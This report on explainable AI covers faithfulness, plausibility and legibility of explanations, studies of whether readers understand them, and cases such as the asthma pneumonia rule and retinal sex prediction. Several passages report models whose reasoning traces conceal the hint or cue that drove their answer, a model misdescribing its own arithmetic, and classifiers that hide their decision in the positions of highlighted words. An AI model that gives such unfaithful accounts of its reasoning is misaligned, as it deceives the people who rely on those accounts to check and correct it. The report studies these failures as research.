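# When Faithful Explanations of Model Reasoning Are Not Understood

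## What makes an explanation faithful, and what it is to understand one

Explainable AI is the field that tries to show people how machine-learning models reach their outputs. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, but a faithful explanation can still be of no use to the person who reads it.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. European data protection law entitles people in that position to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and the EU's highest court had to decide what the company must disclose. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because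 it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The company might instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The algorithm would have been about as accurate an account as anyone could give, but most customers would not have been able to use it.

Explanations of AI models take several forms. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. A heat-map highlights the words of a text, or the regions of an image, that most influenced an output. Some models are simple enough to display in full. A linear model, for example, gives each word or feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights, so a list of the weights describes the whole model. For large networks, researchers also map the internal computation. One such map, the attribution graph, shows which computational steps contribute to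 an output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which this method showed Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside features that do the addition.

### Faithful, plausible, legible, valid

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, and it will give convincing reasons for a model's decisions with no guarantee that those reasons played any part in them. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that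 a judge could read such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the model's actual reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would rely on the model when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided.

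Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the model's input or on its reasoning. For a heat-map, researchers can erase the words it marks as most important and see whether the output changes. For a reasoning trace, they can alter a step that ought to affect the answer. If the answer doesn't change, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues treat the trace as weak evidence about the underlying computation in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

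Legibility is a property of the text alone. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) defines it as how easy a chain of thought is to read and understand, and distinguishes it from how much the model uses the chain. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores traces on length, repetition, changes of direction, and whether a weaker model can finish a partial trace. None of these measures compares the trace with the computation behind it, so a trace that misrepresents the model could score well on all of them.

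Validity concerns the quality of the reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They point out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. The same is true of heat-maps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. A heat-map that highlights the snow faithfully shows what the classifier relied on, but snow is a poor basis for recognising a wolf.

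Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting a chain of thought as faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. That suits their question of when a trace justifies trust. But it leaves no word for an accurate report of bad reasoning, which is what someone looking for faults in a model wants. Keeping faithfulness and validity separate avoids this problem.

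### Faithful or not, understood or not

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and its reader may or may not understand it. All four combinations occur.

- Faithful and understood: a linear model that estimates property prices from two features. In an experiment that Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, summarise, participants could predict its outputs.
- Faithful and not understood: a linear model with eight features. Participants in the same experiment failed to predict that one. At the extreme, Colin and colleagues mention handing someone every parameter of an image classifier, which would be entirely faithful and far too complex to grasp.
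- Unfaithful and understood: a worked answer to a trigonometry problem, which Barez and colleagues describe. The prompt included the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a derivation ending in 4. Analysis of the model's internals found that the written steps had little effect on the answer and that the hint drove it. A reader can follow the derivation, but it describes a process that did not take place.
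- Unfaithful and not understood: a string of dots. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which meaningless dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. They give a reader nothing to follow and show nothing of the computation.

The rest of this report is about failures in which the reader does not understand a faithful explanation, because the reasoning is flawed or too intricate to follow.

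### How researchers measure understanding

In most of this research, understanding means what a reader can do with an explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which reviews such studies, lists tests of whether people can predict the model's behaviour, detect its errors, or pick out the steps that mattered.

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two tests of it. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output when the input changes. Both tests measure how much the explanation improves the person's accuracy.

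Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the counterfactual version with yes/no questions. A follow-up to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might substitute a sports car. Participants had to guess how a "robot", actually a language model, would answer, regardless of their own beliefs. They guessed more accurately after reading the model's explanation of its answer to the original question, though nobody had established that these explanations were faithful. Chen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that a faithful explanation also need not help a person predict anything. A simulatability score therefore does not prove whether an explanation is faithful.

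To save money, many researchers now use a second language model in place of a human reader. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that this model can bypass the explanation. Its score may then be a poor measure of what a person would have gained from reading the explanation.

How much people seem to understand also depends on the task. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and showed some participants reviews with words highlighted according to the model's exact weights. These participants later predicted the model's verdicts on new reviews, without highlights, with 54.5% accuracy. That was about the same as the 53.1% for people who had never seen the weights. The researchers then asked both groups to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its verdict. The group that had seen the weights lowered it by an average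 of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the other group. The researchers interpret this to mean that people can learn and use a few associations without grasping how all the factors combine.

Error-finding can come apart from prediction too. In the property-price experiment, participants could predict the two-feature model and still could not correct its mistakes.

Close reading may not be enough to identify which steps in a reasoning trace mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy and colleagues, 2025) tests this by asking people which earlier step in a trace would change a later one if removed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step's importance by rerunning the model to estimate the probability that it reaches its original answer, first from only the text before the step (V) and then with the step included (Q).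 The difference, Q − V, is the step's "advantage". In one geometry problem, the trace contained two similar self-checks, one questioning the problem setup and the other the coordinates of a point. Both were legible, and nothing in their wording showed which one mattered. The first left the probability unchanged, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

How well people feel they understand is another separate measure. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. One group got no explanations. Another got explanations with real content, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. The third got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run. In a later test, the average error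 was 2.52 years after explanations with real content, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after empty ones. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of it. Similarly, users in Hase and Bansal's study rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but those explanations did not clearly improve prediction.

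### Whether more faithful explanations are more useful

A computer can calculate faithfulness scores without recruiting anyone, so it would be convenient if they predicted how much an explanation helps people. Colin and colleagues tested whether they do, using 1,150 participants and six methods of drawing heat-maps.

The study used three image classifiers. One was the husky and wolf model, where the heat-maps might reveal a bias. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart by shape. The third often confused two species of fox. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's classifications, then predicted how it would classify seven new images shown without heat-maps. Some participants trained with heat-maps and some without, while a control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier, in case any highlighting makes people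 pay more attention. A method's usefulness score was the accuracy of the people who trained with it divided by the accuracy of those who trained with no map, so a score of 1 means the method did not help.

The best method scored 1.34 on the huskies and wolves. After the last round, its users correctly predicted the classifier's output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without maps. The gains were smaller on the leaves, where the best methods scored 1.13. No method helped on the foxes. The irrelevant control maps scored between 0.94 and 1.02.

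Colin and colleagues then scored each method's faithfulness in a standard way, by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell. These scores did not predict usefulness. If anything, methods with higher scores tended to be less useful, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. This is weak evidence that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, because there were only six methods and critics of such metrics object that the score depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. But the result does count against using faithfulness scores as a substitute for testing people.

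Their best guess about the foxes has to do with a limit of heat-maps, which show where in an image the classifier found its evidence but not which features it used. A map can correctly highlight an animal's ears, and the reader still won't know whether their shape, width or some other feature decided the matter. Across the three scenarios, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

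### Reasoning traces are often unfaithful

Much of the recent research on how readers understand explanations uses reasoning traces, which often fail tests of faithfulness. In the most common test, researchers add a hint to a question, keep the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence. In early tests, the traces did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

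Faithfulness also depends on where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, including political ones. They counted how often, when an answer followed the preference, the trace recorded a decision to do so. In every model, the rate was lower when the cue came through a software tool than when it was in the user's own message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

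These figures may make traces look worse than they are. Nwadike and colleagues cite the objection that such tests require a trace to mention everything that influenced the answer. An unmentioned hint can still act through the written steps, so a trace can be incomplete and still help produce the answer. Readers may also not have the trace at all. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look up the chain of thought behind one of the company's mathematical proofs, but the magazine notes that OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

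A study of how people read traces therefore does not necessarily show how they read faithful explanations. It comes closer when the researchers check the text against the model, as Levy and colleagues do by removing steps and Du and colleagues do by rerunning the model from each step. The word weights in the hotel-review experiment are faithful because they are the model. But a list of weights is much simpler to read than a trace, which in current reasoning models can run to more than a thousand steps, so how well people understand weights may be a poor guide to how well they understand traces.

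## Two causes of a puzzling explanation: flawed reasoning and intricate reasoning

A faithful explanation can puzzle its reader because the reasoning it shows is bad, or because the reasoning is good but hard to follow. These can feel the same to the reader, since in both cases the conclusion does not seem to follow from the steps. The difference matters because the reader should reject bad reasoning, but should work harder to understand good reasoning or have someone better able to follow it check it.

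Reasoning is flawed when it rests on an error, an invalid step or an irrelevant feature. The answer may still be right, as when a classifier recognises a wolf by the snow behind it. Reasoning is sound when its steps support its conclusion. It is intricate when it is too long, too interdependent or too unfamiliar in form for its reader to follow. The same proof can therefore be intricate for a student and routine for a specialist, but whether its steps are valid does not depend on the reader.

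Reasoning can also be both flawed and intricate, as in a forty-page derivation with a sign error on page thirty. This is the most awkward case because the intricacy hides the error. A reader who defers to the model accepts the mistake, and a simplified version may leave out the faulty step. Someone has to follow the reasoning before anyone can reject it for the right reason, and until then it is safer not to act on the conclusion.

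### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

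The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

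The rule was a sound explanation because it was exactly what the system used and a doctor could understand it immediately. The flaw was in concluding that a patient did not need a hospital bed because similar patients had rarely died.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have repaired it, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma feature, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and a network had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The reasoning was both flawed and intricate, since nobody could have found the fault by reading a network's weights. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

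Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. For each feature, such as age or temperature, the model has a curve showing how much each value adds to the patient's risk score. The score is the sum of these amounts and terms for ten pairs of features. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk score.

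Some of the other curves are easy to read, but reading them does not settle whether they are flaws. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but they want further investigation before removing the terms. The risk also jumps at around age 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model.

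Whether a model's reasoning is flawed can also depend on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurers, which need to predict how patients will fare under the care they usually get. The model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. According to an earlier abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), asthmatics do have less risk, but only if they get quick and aggressive treatment.

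### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using sound reasoning in an unfamiliar form. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers traced the model's computation and found two parallel paths, rather than the memorised answer or school longhand method they had considered possible. One path estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

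This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. But a reader who expected column addition might think the figure of 92 is a mistake.

When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The method is correct, and most readers would accept the explanation, but the model had not used that method. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. A reader who chose the more familiar of the two accounts would pick the unfaithful one.

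Other models add in ways that far fewer readers would recognise as addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers as a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix with a procedure they call the "Clock" algorithm.

The account of Claude's addition method is incomplete. Even on short prompts, the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding the results for a prompt of tens of words also takes a few hours of human effort. The judgement that the model's addition is sound therefore applies only to the part of the computation that the researchers could see.

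### Too much to follow, or unfamiliar in form

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two complaints about machine learning that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can inspect them in practice. It is nonintuitive when people can read its rules but cannot tell a sensible story about why they hold. The paper quotes an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which style of shoe to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person most often eats for breakfast. That rule is easy to state, but it is a mystery why it would work.

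Their test for inscrutability is simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict the model's output. Prediction is easier when the output changes steadily with the input, when it moves in only one direction, and when it makes no sudden jumps. It gets harder as the number of variables grows.

The last of these can make a model hard to understand even when every part of it is simple. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a doctor could look through them all. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of the same kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It uses 3,956 features and has more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients. For one patient, four of the six were counts of hospital stays over different periods. The researchers acknowledge that six terms do not give a full explanation.

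Sorting and selecting reduce how much a reader has to take in, but they don't make a strange rule easier to understand. Selbst and Barocas argue that an inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are, which may not be in the model at all. They recommend that developers document how they built the model, including the options they considered and rejected.

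Intricate reasoning also comes in two kinds. Some is too much to follow at once, and a reader can make progress by taking it in parts. Some is unfamiliar in form, and the reader needs an argument that the method works, or a test of it. For Claude's addition method, that argument takes only a few sentences. Selbst and Barocas would call the method "unintuitive", meaning unexpected but easy to understand once explained. They would call the asthma rule "counterintuitive", because it is the opposite of what people expect. They reserve "nonintuitive" for relationships that people cannot assess by intuition.

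None of these labels shows whether the reasoning is sound. The readmission model might have faults like the asthma rule among its thousands of terms, and the breakfast rule might be reliable or a coincidence. Selbst and Barocas think intuition can pick out obviously good and obviously bad rules but fails on true patterns that nobody would have imagined, which they regard as the most valuable thing machine learning offers. They also doubt that insisting on causes instead of correlations would help, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

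### A hard case: telling sex from a retinal photograph

Eye specialists cannot readily tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a neural network that predicted sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Their heat-maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, the spot at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. But the maps did not show which features of these regions mattered.

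Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, list their colleagues' guesses. Most were anatomical, such as the thickness of the optic nerve head or the geometry of the blood vessels. A more whimsical guess was that the network had picked up traces of mascara or eyelashes. If so, its reasoning was a flawed way to read retinas, however often it gave the correct answer. If the network was instead using anatomy, it had found something that specialists had missed.

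Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time, and used it to test the guesses. One guess involved the X chromosome. Most women have two, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the light-sensitive cells of the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the idea that it relied on this pattern.

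They then covered parts of photographs with grey squares to see which parts affected the network's output. In 80% of 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect. They therefore examined the blood vessels that branch out from the disc and found that the angles between these vessels differ in men and women. Yamashita and colleagues had already identified the same feature by starting from a known difference in the shape of men's and women's eyes, so the angles are unlikely to be an accident of one network.

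The angles do not explain much of the network's success, though. Dieck and colleagues made an online quiz that taught people to use them, with 50 practice images and then 50 test images. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54%, only slightly better than guessing, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The best players reached about 70%. People may be bad at judging the angles by eye, but the researchers think the network also uses unknown features.

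*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence against the mascara theory. Its network was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the UK Biobank, the source of its training data. It was 78.6% accurate on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used a different camera and had many patients with eye disease. At Moorfields, it was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one. Disease at the fovea should not make mascara harder to detect, so the drop suggests that the network relies on the retina itself.

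Another result from Korot and colleagues is harder to interpret. They had set aside 714 UK Biobank photographs as too poor for specialists to grade, and the network was still right about 77.0% of them. They infer that the network responds to variations in brightness too subtle for people to see. Those variations could come from anatomy or from how the photographs were taken.

The question is still open. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) extended sex prediction to patients with diabetic eye disease. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the features behind the prediction as elusive, even with heat maps.

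Here a reader has no good reason to either reject or trust the reasoning, and studying the heat-map for longer would not help. Researchers made progress by turning each guess into a prediction and testing it on suitable photographs. But testing a model on data from another hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma rule, because other hospitals presumably also send asthmatic patients to intensive care and the pattern would have held there too. Such a test can show that a pattern is real, but a doctor still has to ask whether the decision should be based on it.

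### Faithful explanations that are not plausible

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, discuss language model explanations that are faithful but not plausible. They imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its plausible explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the doctor. A faithful explanation would reveal that the model relies on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the appointment's day of the week. They argue that doctors need the faithful explanation even when it is implausible, because it lets them check whether the model's reasons make medical sense.

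Their other example is a student who asks for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, or may compute it in a way no person would. Agarwal and colleagues think that a faithful account of this would not help the student, and that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would be more useful. They conclude that the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the application.

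This is reasonable, but it treats different problems as one. An explanation that cites the day of the week is implausible because the reasoning is bad, and the doctor should reject the prediction. An unfamiliar way of computing 5! may be sound. Agarwal and colleagues say that faithful explanations can be "non-intuitive" and can be too complex or detailed, but in neither case do they ask whether the reasoning is sound. Their advice to check whether the features make sense to a clinician works well for the day of the week, but it would work badly for a real sign in the retina that is still unknown, because that would also make no sense to a clinician.

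Memorisation is a different case, because "I remembered it" is easy to follow and recall is a reliable way to get 5! right. The explanation disappoints the student because they wanted to know how to calculate a factorial, which is a question about mathematics rather than the model. The textbook method answers that question well, as long as nobody presents it as the way the model got 120.

Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI means explainable AI), go further and argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to score explanation methods. The practice is common; in a review they cite, 68 of the 181 papers that proposed new explanation methods and evaluated them quantitatively used plausibility. Researchers usually measure it by how much the features an explanation highlights overlap with those people have marked as important.

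They first argue that comparing an explanation with human reasoning is the wrong test, because the model may not decide as people do. If a model identifies a wolf by the snow behind it, a heat-map that correctly highlights the snow gets a low score. A faithful account of sound but unfamiliar reasoning would also get a low score.

They also argue that choosing methods by plausibility does harm. If the model stays the same and only the explanations become more plausible, its wrong answers become more convincing along with its right ones. They compared 16 heat-map methods on a task of grading brain tumours from scans. The methods with higher average plausibility also more often gave convincing explanations when the model was wrong. Differences in faithfulness might account for some of this. The five most faithful methods showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a proper test.

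A further part is mathematical. Suppose that an AI is right with probability A and a person working alone is right with probability H. The person accepts the AI's answer with probability p, depending on how plausible the explanation is, and otherwise keeps their own. If plausibility has nothing to do with whether either of them is right, the accuracy of the pair is

pA + (1 − p)H

This is an average of A and H, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, accepting half of the AI's answers gives 85%, and the best policy is to accept them all. For the pair to do better than either alone, the person must accept right answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones. Plausible explanations can help only if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

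The argument assumes that plausibility influences what people accept, and Jin and colleagues found some evidence for this. They had 35 neurosurgeons each grade 25 brain scans with the help of an AI model and its heat-maps. The surgeons also rated how closely each heat-map matched their own clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when a surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. The evidence is indirect because a surgeon who had already reached the same grade as the AI may have rated its heat-map more highly for that reason.

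The best reply is that people need plausibility to find flaws. Doctors caught the asthma rule because it was implausible. If they had set aside their expectations about what makes medical sense, they would have had no reason to question it. This reply is convincing, but it defends using plausibility to judge the model's reasoning, which the doctors did with an explanation they already knew to be faithful. Jin and colleagues object to using plausibility to judge the explanation itself. They accept much of the reply, noting that an implausible explanation of a right answer can help people detect a bias or discover something new. They would also keep plausibility as an intermediate measure of how well explanations help people verify decisions.

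### How strong a warning is puzzlement?

When a reader is puzzled by an explanation they know to be faithful, how likely the reasoning is to be flawed depends on how often sound reasoning puzzles the same reader. An example with invented numbers shows this.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 explanations, 100 show flawed reasoning and 900 show sound reasoning. If the reader is puzzled by 60% of the explanations with flawed reasoning and 20% of those with sound reasoning, then 60 of the first group and 180 of the second are puzzling. Of these 240 puzzling explanations, 60 show flawed reasoning, which is 25%, compared with 10% of all explanations. Puzzlement is therefore a useful warning here, although three out of four puzzling explanations still show sound reasoning.

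If the sound reasoning becomes more intricate and its explanations puzzle the reader half the time, 450 of them will be puzzling. There are still 60 puzzling explanations of flawed reasoning, so their share of all puzzling explanations falls to about 12%.

| How often sound reasoning puzzles the reader | Puzzling and flawed | Puzzling and sound | Share of puzzling explanations that are flawed | Share of other explanations that are flawed |
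|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 180 | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 60 | 450 | 12% | 8% |
| 60% | 60 | 540 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, sound and flawed reasoning are equally puzzling, so the reader's reaction is no evidence of whether the reasoning is flawed. The final column shows that as sound reasoning grows more intricate, a reader's lack of puzzlement also becomes weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound.

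This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The ratio between the two rates of puzzlement determines how much the odds of a flaw change. In the first row the ratio is 60 to 20, so being puzzled triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9. In the second it is 60 to 50, so the odds rise by only a fifth.

The example keeps the proportion of flawed reasoning at 10%, which may be too low for longer reasoning because it has more places to go wrong. If 20% of longer reasoning were flawed and sound reasoning puzzled the reader half the time, 23% of puzzling explanations would describe flawed reasoning, almost as many as in the first row. But most of that 23% would come from the higher rate of flaws, and a reader could have estimated a 20% chance of a flaw without looking at the explanation.

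Nobody has measured these rates for faithful explanations in general. The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments that Jin and colleagues cite. In two medical imaging tasks, heat-maps for wrong predictions were no less plausible than those for right ones, which corresponds to the last row of the table. In a separate analysis of brain tumour grading, plausibility correlated weakly to moderately (about 0.3 to 0.4) with the quality of the model's decisions. Both results concern wrong answers rather than flawed reasoning, and the heat-maps came from methods that do not always reflect the model accurately.

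## Accurate explanations that readers misinterpret

An accurate explanation can seem easy to follow and still give the reader the wrong idea of what the model did. Such misreadings are hard to catch because nothing prompts the reader to look again.

### Highlights that hide a decision

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how this can happen with a type of text classifier that researchers designed to be faithful. The classifier has two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words. A predictor then sees only those words and chooses a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. In symbols, the prediction for a text x is

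m(x) = m_p(h ⊙ x), where h = m_s(x)

Here m_s is the selector, m_p is the predictor, h is the pattern of highlighted positions, and h ⊙ x is the text with only the highlighted words visible. Researchers generally accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. A user could then dispute a decision by pointing to a word the model wrongly left out. A developer could tell whether an error came from selecting the wrong words or from making the wrong prediction from the right ones.

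The selector can work out the label itself and pass it to the predictor in code. For example, it might highlight words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. The predictor could then get the label from the positions and ignore the words. The selector could also encode the label in its choice of words or punctuation, such as by highlighting commas for one label and full stops for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a way that its reader does not expect.

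*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that such a code can convey the label by highlighting a single feature. The proof covers methods that train the selector and predictor together, and it assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as labels. If training also penalises long highlights, this one-feature code is the best solution. To convey a rating out of five stars, for example, the selector could highlight the first word for one star, the second for two stars, and so on.

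Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real systems might do this by training a separate classifier to guess the decisions of three published designs from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews with two possible labels, the guesses were right 69.1% of the time for one design and 54.2% for another, compared with 50% by chance. On news articles in four categories, the guesses were right between 35% and 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

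These results could arise even if the predictor uses only the words. For example, if unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, the positions will predict the label. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that they have not proved the predictors used the positions, only that nothing guarantees they didn't.

Their second test has a better comparison. They predicted each model's decisions from the length of the text and its counts of commas, full stops, capital letters and similar marks, first using the full text and then only the highlighted part. Predictions from the highlighted part were more accurate for every combination of design and dataset they report. For one design, accuracy on the film reviews rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. The selectors had concentrated information about the label in features that most readers would ignore.

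A model can also mislead readers without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly labels it negative. Its selector chooses that label because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but it passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. This could happen if developers trained the selector to imitate human highlights, since people would avoid giving a country's name as their reason. The reader concludes that the model gave too much weight to a mild complaint, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the label.

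Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. They do not measure how often it occurs, and they point out that simulatability tests may not detect it.

Whether the highlight in this example is faithful depends on what it is supposed to show. The design guarantees that the predictor saw only "disappointed". But a reader will probably conclude that the model labelled the review negative because of that word, which is false. Closer reading would not reveal the error, because the highlight leaves out the step that decided the label, so the fault lies with the explanation rather than the reader.

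### The intentions that readers assign

Jacovi and Goldberg use two terms from social science to describe the problem. Causal attribution is identifying which events led to which, and social attribution is assigning an intention or a habit of thought to whoever or whatever acted. People readily make social attributions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. Similarly, if a translation system always makes "doctor" masculine, a user may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although the system has no explicit beliefs.

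A reader might assume that a highlight is meant either as a summary or as evidence. If it is a summary, the model first selects the important words and then decides using only those. If it is evidence, the model decides first and then selects words that support its decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. The highlight may not be a summary, because the selector may have settled on a label before choosing the words. It is not evidence for an earlier decision either, because the model is designed to decide only after selecting the words.

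An explanation has aligned faithfulness when it accurately describes the causal steps behind a model's decision and the model also behaves as the reader's social attribution (the intent the reader sees in those steps) implies. An aligned explanation need not be plausible. If a reader concludes from an explanation that a classifier identified a wolf by the snow behind it, and the classifier did so, the explanation is aligned even though the reasoning is bad.

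### Two ways to prevent hidden decisions

The remedy that Jacovi and Goldberg propose is called predict-select-verify. The predictor first reads the full text and chooses a label. The selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same label:

m_p(h ⊙ x) = m_p(x)

The predictor makes the decision first, so the selector cannot covertly make it through the text it selects. The method also does not reduce accuracy, whereas select-then-predict models usually make more mistakes than models that use the whole text.

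However, the guarantee is only that the highlighted words are enough to produce the label, not that they were the reason for it. Suppose the predictor reads the whole film review and labels it negative because of "Iran". The word "disappointed" could still pass the check, because it would probably lead to "negative" on its own. A reader could correctly treat "disappointed" as supporting evidence for the label, but would still be wrong to treat it as the model's reason.

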